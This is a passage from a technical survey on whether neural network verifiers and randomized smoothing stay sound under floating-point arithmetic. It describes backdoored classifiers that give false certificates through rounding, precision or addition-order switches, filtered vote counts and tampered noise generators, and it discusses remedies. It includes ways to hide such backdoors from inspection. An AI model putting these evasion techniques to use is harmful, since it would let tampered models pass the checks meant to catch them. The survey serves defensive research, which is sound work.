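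Standard attacks found the simple backdoor. Projected gradient descent succeeded on more than 30% of the images and a second method on more than 90%. Zombori and colleagues then changed the trigger to a pattern of light and dark in a 3 by 3 block of pixels. Both attacks missed it, and their success rates fell below 3%, the same level as on the original network. A buyer who used both verification and standard attacks could therefore have accepted the backdoored network.

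In preliminary tests, three other verifiers also certified backdoored networks, though one of them, RefinePoly, did so for only 33 of 980 images and was inconclusive on the rest.

### Removing a verifier's safety cushion

CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, did not certify Jia and Rinard's dimmed images because its bounds were loose. Jia and Rinard therefore designed a network for which the bounds are nearly tight.

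The network takes a 13 by 13 image and has random weights. Jia and Rinard set the biases so that every neuron in the early layers stays active throughout the ball around a chosen image. These layers then behave as a single linear function, which CROWN can bound exactly. The next layer has one neuron, u, whose input is that function's output plus a bias. They made this bias as large as possible without letting u's input become positive anywhere in the ball. The input's maximum is exactly zero, reached at one corner, so in exact arithmetic u outputs 0 throughout the ball.

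The network compares u with a constant score of 10^-7. In exact arithmetic the constant is always larger, and CROWN certifies the image. In the real program, a rounding error near the corner can push u above 10^-7 and change the answer. Jia and Rinard started at the corner and made tiny random changes for up to 10,000 rounds. They found a false certificate for each of the five convolution routines they used in their other experiments.

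The discrepancy arises partly because verifiers often merge consecutive active layers into one matrix to save time, whereas the program computes the layers one after another. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent but round differently.

Scores around 10^-7 would look odd, but a final layer could multiply them by 10 million and limit them to between −2 and 2. Splitting the multiplication across several layers with small factors could hide it. The experiment shows that loose bounds offer no protection against an attacker who designs the weights. It does not show how easily someone could build the same weakness into a useful classifier, because this small random network performs no real task.

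### Large constants that cancel

Murray started from useful classifiers and made their rounding errors larger. The method adds one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, and the next layer subtracts what this adds to the class scores. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active.

They do not cancel in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart. A hidden value of 0.73 becomes 1,000,000.73, which the computer stores as 1,000,000.75. The next layer multiplies these large values by its weights and adds the results, causing further rounding errors of similar relative size. Subtracting the constant restores the small class scores but leaves the errors in them. Murray found that the gap between the computed and exact scores grew by a factor of about a million.

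The modified network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. Tobler and colleagues' certifier, which calculates in exact fractions, certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. It could not detect the change because its Lipschitz constants depend on the weights, not the added constants. Murray then searched the certified balls for 8-bit images that the 32-bit program classified differently, and repeated the experiment on two other datasets.

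| Dataset | Constant added | Certified test images with a false certificate | Share of all certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The last two networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

The same search had found no false certificates for the unmodified networks, whose rounding errors are far smaller.

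### Why bounds along one order can miss another

Murray's networks give wrong results on a small share of images. Szász and colleagues built networks that give wrong results on almost every image, but only in certain deployment environments. Their attack exploits the difference between theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, and practical soundness, which concerns the deployed program.

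A verifier that uses interval arithmetic can still miss the deployed program's result if the two add numbers in different orders. Suppose the verifier adds 1, 1 and 16,777,216 (2^24), in that order, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. It gets 2 and then 16,777,218. Both results are exact, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A program that starts with the large number rounds back to 16,777,216 after adding each 1, so its result lies outside the interval.

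Szász and colleagues prove that the interval always contains both the exact sum and the floating-point result for the order of addition the verifier used. Interval arithmetic is therefore practically sound if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. If the program can add in any order, the verifier can still get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result.

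No simple sorting rule finds that order. Adding from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest sum, even though a large number can absorb the small ones that follow. For 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, whose exact sum is 2^24 + 3.75, it gives 2^24 + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the smallest or largest possible result is NP-hard in general. Other researchers have proved this for the closely related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error.

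More elaborate verifiers have the same weakness. For a sum of fixed numbers, the linear expressions in CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, adds an allowance for rounding, but the allowance is too small for the sum of nine ones and 2^24. A program that adds 2^24 first loses all nine ones and returns 2^24, but if DeepZ adds the ones first, its interval starts above 2^24 and excludes the program's result.

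### Networks that detect their environment

Szász and colleagues used this effect to build a switch into a network. They added a neuron whose inputs are always 1, so its output is the sum of its weights and bias. In the first switch, this sum is the earlier example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Further neurons either leave every answer unchanged or shift every answer to the next digit, depending on this output and not on the image.

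They put the switch into the MNIST network that Zombori and colleagues had used. One version, designed to misbehave in 32-bit arithmetic, had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A second version was designed to misbehave in 64-bit arithmetic instead. The accuracy stayed above zero because shifting the answer corrects a few of the original network's mistakes.

Three more networks behave differently depending on the order of addition. In each, the switch neuron adds a list of numbers that includes ω, which is now 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit.

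- Order1 adds four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, and repeats this 15 times. From left to right, every 1 disappears and the result is 0. The network misbehaves if the result is anything else.
- Order2 adds 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, then −ω. From left to right the result is 2. The network misbehaves if the result is 0, which happens when ω comes before about half of the small numbers.
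- Order3 adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. From left to right the result is 512. The network misbehaves if the result is 0, which requires ω to come first or second.

Szász and colleagues ran these networks on one computer with two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux. The table shows the accuracy in each environment.

| Environment | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU, 1 image at a time | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
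| PyTorch, CPU, 10 images | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU, 1 image | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU, 10 images | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU, 1 image | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU, 10 images | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU, 1 image | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU, 10 images | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

Changing only the batch size turned Order1's backdoor on or off in three of the four combinations of library and processor. Order2 misbehaved in one environment, and Order3 in none.

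### Ten verifier configurations

Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of existing verifiers on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The exact verifiers certify 97 of these images for the original network. For a backdoored network, a verifier counts as successful only if it certifies none, because the network misclassifies every image once the switch is on.

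| Verifier | Arithmetic and hardware | Precision switch | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit, GPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | 32-bit, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, GPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
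| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | found | missed |
| RefinePoly | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | found | missed |
| DeepZ | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | found | missed |
| RefineZono | 64-bit, CPU | missed | found | found | missed |

None of the ten configurations was practically sound. When a verifier missed a backdoor, it usually certified about as many images as it did for the original network. DeepPoly, for example, certified 96 images for the network with the precision switch, although that network is almost always wrong in 32-bit arithmetic.

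The successes on Order1 are weak evidence of practical soundness. The exact sum of its list is 15, so the ideal network misbehaves too, and a verifier only has to bound that network correctly to succeed. MIPVerify and MN-BaB also triggered the backdoor in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, because the four verifiers either used wider intervals or happened to add the numbers in a different order.

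The precision switch provides the strongest practical evidence. Nine of the ten configurations calculate in 64-bit arithmetic, but image classifiers normally run in 32-bit, so this mismatch can easily arise in ordinary use. (For the 32-bit configuration of β-CROWN, the researchers used the network that misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic.)

The evidence from Order3 is weaker because none of the eight environments triggered its backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still find the backdoor, since it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use. This is a fair requirement for a certificate that is supposed to hold on any machine. But if a user's program always adds in an order that doesn't trigger the backdoor, the certificates for Order3 may well be true for that user.

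### When the weights come from someone else

These attacks pose little risk to an organization that trains and certifies its own network, unless an intruder alters the weights. The threat is more realistic for networks that the organization buys or downloads from a public website. Zombori and colleagues also expect official certification of AI systems to involve verifiers, which would give suppliers a motive to mislead the verifier. The supplier may also control how the finished product runs the network, including the order of addition, because the certificate covers only the network's structure and weights.

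Simple checks would expose most of the networks described here. A buyer who ran a test set on the deployment machine would notice an accuracy of 0.11%. Szász and colleagues acknowledge that their very large weights are easy to spot, and that they paid little attention to hiding them because their motivation was theoretical. Murray's constants of a million or more would also stand out to anyone who inspected the network.

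A determined attacker could avoid these checks. Szász and colleagues suggest spreading the large weights over several layers and making the backdoor depend on both the environment and the image. For example, it might activate only with 32-bit arithmetic and a bright top left pixel. Ordinary test images would then not trigger it, even on a machine that uses 32-bit arithmetic, and a 64-bit verifier could still miss it.

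Two later attacks are closer to practical use, although neither study tested certificates. Chen and colleagues built models in which a trigger pattern has no effect until the buyer compiles the model. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers. Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious before compilation. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while predictions for ordinary inputs stayed the same. The attack divides the network at an activation layer and uses that layer to magnify the tiny differences that compilation causes. If a buyer certified the model before compiling it, the certificates would apply to the version in which the trigger does nothing.

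Möller, Imgrund and colleagues made standard ImageNet classifiers give different answers to a chosen image on different Nvidia GPUs (*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, 2026). The attack first adjusts the weights until the image's two highest scores are almost equal. It then tries small changes, such as reordering the weights or flipping a few of their bits, until two GPUs disagree. In 32-bit arithmetic, this succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of GPUs except one pair that always computes identical results on ResNet-18. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The method can handle only a few images at once, and its success rate stays above 50% for up to four.

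Certification would offer some protection against this second attack. The decision boundary passes very close to the chosen image, so a sound certifier should not certify it at any ordinary radius. But the buyer would have to check that particular image, and certifiers also fail to certify many harmless images.

Both kinds of backdoor depend on finely balanced weights, so small changes can disrupt them. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed each weight by up to one part in a billion. Accuracy stayed the same, but the two large weights no longer cancelled. About half the time, this turned the backdoor off permanently. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of the test images. One further training step left at most 6% of the hardware-attack backdoors working. A buyer who makes such a change should certify the altered network and deploy exactly those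 weights. Zombori and colleagues warn that other numerical attacks may survive this defence.

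## Does randomized smoothing survive floating-point arithmetic?

Randomized smoothing, as usually implemented, is unsound in floating-point arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built classifiers that receive large certified radii even though they assign a different class to 8-bit images very close to the certified one. They found no clear sign of the problem in ordinary trained networks, and their fix adds almost no overhead for 8-bit images.

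### What the proof assumes

As described earlier, a smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary network F most often assigns to copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If F assigns class c with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the answer stays c for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For p = 0.9, the radius is about 1.28σ.

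The certifier estimates this probability in two stages. It picks the class from a small sample of noisy copies, then uses a larger, fresh sample to compute a lower bound on that class's probability. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001 as standard practice.

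The proof relies on overlap. The noisy copies of two nearby images follow two Gaussian distributions of the same shape with slightly different centres. If a set of noisy inputs has probability p around the first image, its probability around a second image at distance d is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

With p = 0.9 and both σ and d equal to 0.5, the bound is Φ(0.28), or 61%, so class c keeps its majority. The bound holds for any set of inputs, however irregular.

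The proof holds for any program F, even a random one, as long as its answer for one noisy copy doesn't depend on earlier copies. Voráček and Hein give the example of a program that breaks this condition by returning one class for its first million calls and another afterwards. Rounding errors inside the network don't invalidate the certificate, because it applies to whatever function the program computes. But a network can compute a different function on another machine, so an operator should count the votes in the deployment environment.

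The weak point is the addition of noise, because the proof assumes that the noise and pixels are real-valued, but the program adds floating-point numbers and rounds the results.

### Traces in the last digits

A toy computer that stores three significant decimal digits illustrates the problem. If a pixel value is 0.824 and the noise is −0.731, the noisy value is 0.093, which has only three decimal places. If the pixel value is 0, the noisy value equals the noise, which could be 0.0931. No three-digit noise value can turn 0.824 into 0.0931, so a noisy value of 0.0931 rules out 0.824 as the original value.

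A program can check this by subtracting 0.824 and adding it back. The subtraction gives −0.7309, which rounds to −0.731, and the addition gives 0.093 instead of 0.0931. For a noisy value that came from 0.824, the same two operations almost always return the value unchanged.

Voráček and Hein's simplest classifier applies this test to a single number x. With a = 210/255, it returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x in floating point, and 0 otherwise. They smoothed it with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples. At x = a, essentially every noisy copy passed the test. A simple confidence bound gives p = 0.994, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26. The tighter bound that certifiers normally use gives a radius of 1.9.

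The input 0 is 0.82 away from a, well inside either radius. Only 46% of its noisy copies pass the test, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there and the certificate is false. If the two distributions overlapped as the proof assumes, at least 81% would have passed.

### False certificates for CIFAR-10

The classifier can apply the test to every pixel value in an image and answer 1 only if all of them pass, which compounds small differences between the distributions. At σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found that for most pixel values, at least 1% of the noisy values could not have come from a particular neighbour at most two grey levels away. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are changed to such neighbours, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies of the original,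 probably none could have come from both images.

They built such a classifier for each CIFAR-10 test image, and smoothing certified the image at a radius of 3.8. Then they raised 512 randomly chosen pixel values by one grey level each, an ℓ2 change of 0.089. At most 20% of the noisy copies now passed, so the smoothed answer changed at about a fortieth of the certified radius.

The attacks on ordinary networks described earlier relied on differences far smaller than one grey level. Here both images are on the 8-bit grid, so an attacker who can only upload files could use the false certificate.

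A larger construction uses a classifier that stores 1,000 test images, 500 from each of two groups of classes. If a noisy input could have come from a stored image, the classifier returns that image's correct group. Otherwise it chooses a group based only on whether the first pixel value is above or below the middle of the scale. Smoothing certified all 1,000 images at a radius of 3. Yet for each image, shifting the first value by 240 grey levels and every other value by one changes the answer, and the length of this change is at most 1. Some of these shifts push values outside the permitted range, so not all the altered images are valid 8-bit files.

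Ordinary linear and ReLU layers can implement the test. Voráček and Hein suggest that a dishonest supplier could combine this classifier with a normal network and use the classifier only near images from a known or leaked test set. A certification agency would then see excellent certificates, while customers would get the normal network. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the laboratory test and lowered their emissions during it.

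The trick works if every step uses the same number format, either 32-bit or 64-bit. It will probably fail if the program converts pixels in 32-bit arithmetic and then adds noise in 64-bit, because the conversion has already destroyed the low-order digits.

### Sampling whole grey levels

One possible remedy is to treat rounding as a tiny attack and certify F against it at every noisy copy. But for the deep networks commonly used in smoothing, the usual bounds on the Lipschitz constant are between 10^30 and 10^130, which is far too large to certify anything.

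Rounding each noisy image to a coarse grid works better, because it removes the low-order digits. But some values lie so close to a rounding threshold that a floating-point error could push them across. With a grid of about 1/100 and 32-bit arithmetic, Voráček and Hein estimate that 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images have no such values. If the certifier counts the other 14% of ImageNet images as votes against the class, p cannot exceed 0.86 and the radius cannot exceed 1.08σ. The noise is also slightly wrong, because its generator uses floating point too.

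Their full repair avoids both problems by never adding floating-point noise:

1. Put a rounding step in front of the network that moves each noisy pixel value to the nearest whole grey level. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the rounding step and the network together.
2. Calculate the probability of every whole-number shift, which is the area under the Gaussian curve from half a level below it to half a level above. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, a shift of zero has a probability of 0.63%.
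3. Draw the shifts directly. The program divides the range of 64-bit integers into sections whose sizes match these probabilities, draws a random integer and looks up its section. Software with arbitrary precision calculates the boundaries between sections once, in advance.
4. Add each shift to its original pixel value. Both are whole numbers, so the sum is exact and its last digits contain no trace of the original.

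Step 4 of the repair requires the original pixel values to be on the 8-bit grid. When the original value is a whole grey level, rounding the noisy value gives the same result as rounding the noise and then adding it, so one table of probabilities serves all 256 levels. The grid after rounding should also match the original one, because using steps of 1/256 instead of 1/255 would require 256 times as many calculations for the table.

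A random integer that falls exactly on a boundary is ambiguous, and the certifier can count that noisy image as a vote against the class. For 100,000 noisy ImageNet images, the chance that this happens even once is below 4 in a million.

With the repair, the one-number example receives a radius of 0.6, which excludes the input 0.82 away. The final calculation of p and R still uses floating point, but rounding both downwards, as in interval arithmetic, would account for the rounding error.

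For real-valued inputs, the program can build a separate table for each pixel value, which is slow, or it can first round the input to a grid and reduce the radius by the distance the input moved. With a grid spacing of 1/1000, the radius shrinks by at most 0.028 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.19 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

### Cost, and the effect on trained networks

Sampling this way is slower, but the program can reuse one set of noise for all images. With reuse, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and an ImageNet image took 8.67 instead of 8.65. With new noise for every image, the times rose to 31.7 and 129 seconds. Reuse does not weaken any single certificate, but failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set could cause failures for many images.

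Voráček and Hein compared the two methods on networks that other researchers had trained for smoothing. The table shows the share of test images that each method classified correctly and certified.

| Images, noise and radius | Standard smoothing | Repaired smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, radius 1 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1, radius 2 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
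| ImageNet, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5, radius 1 | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1, radius 2 | 21.1% | 21.0% |

The largest difference in the CIFAR-10 tests was one percentage point, in favour of the repaired method. If these networks relied on the low-order digits, removing those digits should have changed the results much more. This suggests that ordinary networks are unaffected, but Voráček and Hein caution that the lack of a counterexample does not prove it.

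### Rounding or bad luck?

Jin and colleagues reported false smoothing certificates for an ordinary trained network, a small one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They applied their rounding search to it and tried 1,000 slightly different perturbations for each image. An attack succeeded if any perturbation within the certified radius changed the majority vote.

| Noise level σ | Success with 100 noisy copies | Success with 10,000 noisy copies |
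|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and doubt that rounding explains it. A vote among a limited number of noisy copies can pick the wrong class by chance, and an attacker who tries many candidate inputs will eventually find one for which it does. Suppose the correct class would receive 52% of the votes if the number of copies were unlimited. A vote of 100 copies would pick the wrong class about 31% of the time, so at least one error in 1,000 attempts is almost certain. With 10,000 copies, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 attempts is about 3%.

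The fall in the success rates fits this explanation, since taking more samples should not remove rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the certificate's permitted failure probability. Their results are therefore weak evidence that rounding breaks smoothing for ordinary networks, but they show that a deployed vote of only 100 copies can contradict a valid certificate.

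### Counting only the confident votes

An error in counting votes has produced false certificates for an ordinary trained network, at distances where rounding does not matter. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines the published code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or lower. The code puts each class's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula, but the proof requires its share of all noisy copies. If the program keeps one copy in ten and 90% of those vote for a class, the correct value of p is 0.09, not 0.9.

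They attacked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and chose the images without regard to the network's answers. For 12 of them, they found a change inside the certified radius that altered the smoothed answer. These changes had ℓ2 lengths from 0.13 to 0.47. They confirmed each case with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of both the original and the altered image, and corrected for the number of tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain the results.

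With a correct calculation, the share of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly and certified beyond a radius of 0.5 fell from 60% to 32%. The same network without the filter reached 39%, so the filter's apparent benefit came from the error.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Smoothing also depends on the source of its noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) studies an attacker who can alter the random number generator but not the network or the image. The attacker could be a cloud provider or someone who has tampered with a software library.

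If the actual noise has a smaller standard deviation than the σ in the certificate formula, the certified radius is too large. Suppose the decision boundary of F is flat and lies at distance d from the image. With noise of standard deviation σ/2, the winning class receives a share Φ(2d/σ) of the votes. The formula still uses σ, so it gives a radius of 2d, twice the true distance.

Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. PCG64 produces random 64-bit integers, which NumPy turns into Gaussian noise by dividing the bell curve into slices of equal area. The lowest eight bits choose a slice, the ninth sets the sign, and the others set the position within the slice. One attack changes sign bits so that more of the noise is positive, which leaves some directions around the image poorly sampled. Another changes the bits that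 choose the slice so that more of the noise falls near zero.

The attacks were tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25. The shares below cover the images whose predicted class was the same with the original and altered generators.

| Change to the noise | Images whose radius more than doubled | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All noise made positive | 18% | 81-fold |
| Some negative noise made positive | 5% | 18-fold |
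| Strong shift towards zero | 16% | 41-fold |
| Weak shift towards zero | 4% | 6-fold |

The 81-fold increase probably comes from an image whose correct radius was close to zero, but even a doubled radius is dangerous. Dahiya and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet experiment in which attacks on smoothed classifiers succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice that radius.

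Standard tests can miss the tampering if the sample is too short. Three of the 15 tests for random number generators published by NIST, the US standards institute, detected every attack on streams of a million bits. They were effective against the two subtlest attacks only above about 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits. A separate test checked whether 5,000 noise values followed a Gaussian distribution. It caught all the sign attacks but missed the weak shift towards zero.

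Voráček and Hein's repair assumes a fair source of random bits, so it doesn't solve this problem. It would largely neutralize the sign and slice attacks, which change only an integer's lowest nine bits, because its table lookup depends mainly on the highest bits. But an attacker who controls the generator could change the highest bits instead. Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues add that the conversion of random integers into Gaussian noise also needs protection.

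### Discrete noise and current practice

*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) used whole-number noise before Voráček and Hein did. It smooths networks that compute in integers, with noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of the bell curve there, instead of the area under the curve around it.

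Rounded Gaussian noise is ordinary Gaussian noise followed by a rounding step, so the original theorem still applies. Discrete Gaussian noise needs a new theorem, and Voráček and Hein found a gap in the one in the 2021 paper. Its radius formula uses a quantile that moves in whole steps, so different vote shares can give the same quantile, but part of the proof requires those shares to be equal. Voráček and Hein could not confirm that the method is correct.

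The rounded-noise repair does not seem to have become standard practice, although Voráček and Hein implemented one version by changing only two lines of an existing program and adding one class. The reference code for *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* last changed in May 2019, three years before they published the repair. Khilji and colleagues still add ordinary floating-point noise in their 2026 experiments. They cite Voráček and Hein and state that their own guarantees hold only in real arithmetic.

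## Which verifiers account for floating-point execution, and what does it cost?

Most neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so their certificates may not hold for the program that actually runs. A few tools also bound the network's rounding errors, and the most practical so far is Murray's 2026 Lipschitz check. On five of six test networks, the share of inputs it certified was at most about six percentage points lower than with the same check in exact arithmetic, but on CIFAR-10 it lost more than half of the certificates.

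### Verifiers that assume exact arithmetic

Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. They all compute in floating point but do not account for its errors. Such tools do well in VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT fourth, NNV fifth and CORA sixth.

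The contest nevertheless judges these tools against ONNX Runtime, a floating-point program. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool could therefore correctly prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic and still lose 150 points if another tool finds an input for which ONNX Runtime's rounding errors break the property.

Across the main track's 3,373 problems, Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include missing counterexamples, so it is unclear from them how many errors, if any, came from rounding. The organizers eventually want every tool to supply a checkable proof when it reports that a property holds. Checking these proofs would expose mistakes in a verifier's arithmetic, but not rounding in the deployed network.

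### Verifiers that control their own rounding

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, rounds its bounds outwards, like the interval arithmetic described earlier, but guarantees this only on CPUs. Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let programs control the direction of rounding. PyRAT came third in the 2026 contest on a machine with a GPU, so its score doesn't show how much sound rounding affects performance.

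In July 2026, Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a verifier that rounds outwards on GPUs as well. JET repeatedly splits the input region into smaller boxes. It discards a box once its bounds rule out a counterexample there, and stops if the midpoint of a box is a counterexample. Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other tools on nine problems with known answers, allowing five minutes for each.

JET made no mistakes, but it solved only two problems, both by finding a counterexample. On the same two problems, the CPU version of α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. With sound rounding on a CPU, PyRAT gave no wrong answers but finished only one problem. Tsao and Talbot switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that these tools normally run first. α,β-CROWN answered every problem in this benchmark correctly in 2025 with its contest settings.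 Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic, but they did not rule out ordinary programming errors, and nine problems are a small sample.

Tobler and colleagues' certifier calculates with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of its code. One of their tests shows why they wanted such a proof. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially the same. Because of a programming error, an earlier certifier then computed a constant that was far too small and reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images correctly and robustly at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

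Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt, a newer Lipschitz network with up to two billion parameters, uses reduced precision during training to keep its Lipschitz constant small more efficiently. The constant is valid only if the arithmetic of the whole pipeline is accurate enough, and checking the final certification step does not establish that.

PyRAT on a CPU, JET, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier can all produce trustworthy bounds for the network in exact arithmetic, but none of them accounts for rounding when the network itself runs.

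### Verifiers that bound the rounded network

ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich, is meant to account for the network's rounding as well. It includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. After each multiplication in its analysis, GPUPoly lowers the product's lower bound to the next floating-point number and raises the upper bound to the next one. It then adds the bounds with outward rounding. Its developers say the resulting certificate holds for any order of addition, and Murray assumes this is true.

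The claim fails for the sum of nine ones and 2^24, which Szász and colleagues used to test DeepZ. Suppose GPUPoly's method adds the ones first in 32-bit arithmetic. The lower limits for the ones add up to just under 9. The lower limit for 2^24 is 2^24 − 1, so the total is just under 2^24 + 8, which rounds down to 16,777,222. If a program starts with 2^24 instead, each addition of 1 rounds back to 2^24, and the program returns 16,777,216, which is below the lower limit. Widening each product by one step does not account for the rounding errors in the additions, which depend on their order.

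ERAN's standard interface also makes GPUPoly analyse a 64-bit execution, although image classifiers normally run at 32-bit precision or lower. GPUPoly has a 32-bit mode, but Murray had to modify the interface to use it.

FMIPVerify instead encodes the rounded network as a mixed-integer linear program, using ranges of real numbers to cover the rounding errors. Its published tests used handwritten digits and clothing pictures shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

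One can also translate the network into a C program and give it to a general software verifier. The program specifies every operation and its order, and these verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a tool can find. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

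Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all of which reported faults that did not exist. ESBMC, which they help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

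Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers but at most 10% in any group of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any of the problems about networks of 64 to 512 neurons taken from VNN-COMP. ESBMC's 2026 version made no mistakes, down from ten in the 2025 version, but it solved only 114 problems, down from 231.

While preparing these problems, Manino and colleagues compared exact and floating-point verdicts. They took 208 properties for which VNN-COMP tools had reported counterexamples and ran those counterexamples in the translated C programs. The counterexamples for two of the properties no longer worked. The verdict may therefore depend on the implementation even for properties not designed to exploit rounding, though probably not often.

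A proof about a C program applies only if the deployed system runs that program. This is realistic for a small controller in a vehicle or aircraft, but less so for an image classifier on a GPU, where a library chooses the algorithms.

| Tool | Covers its own rounding | Covers the network's rounding |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NNV | no | no |
| PyRAT | on CPUs only | no |
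| JET | yes | no |
| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | yes, by using exact fractions | no |
| ERAN's DeepPoly and GPUPoly | yes | partly, because the order of addition can matter |
| FMIPVerify | yes | yes, tested on very small images |
| Software verifiers for C programs | yes, but several give wrong answers | yes, for the translated program |
| Murray's certifier | yes | yes, for any order of addition in a known number format |

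### Adding rounding to a Lipschitz check

The ordinary Lipschitz check certifies an image x if the margin m(x) is greater than L × ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. Rounding undermines this check in two places. The program computes only a rounded margin, m̂(x), so the exact m(x) is not available for the check. The program also computes m̂(x′) instead of m(x′) at any other input x′ in the ball of radius ε around x.

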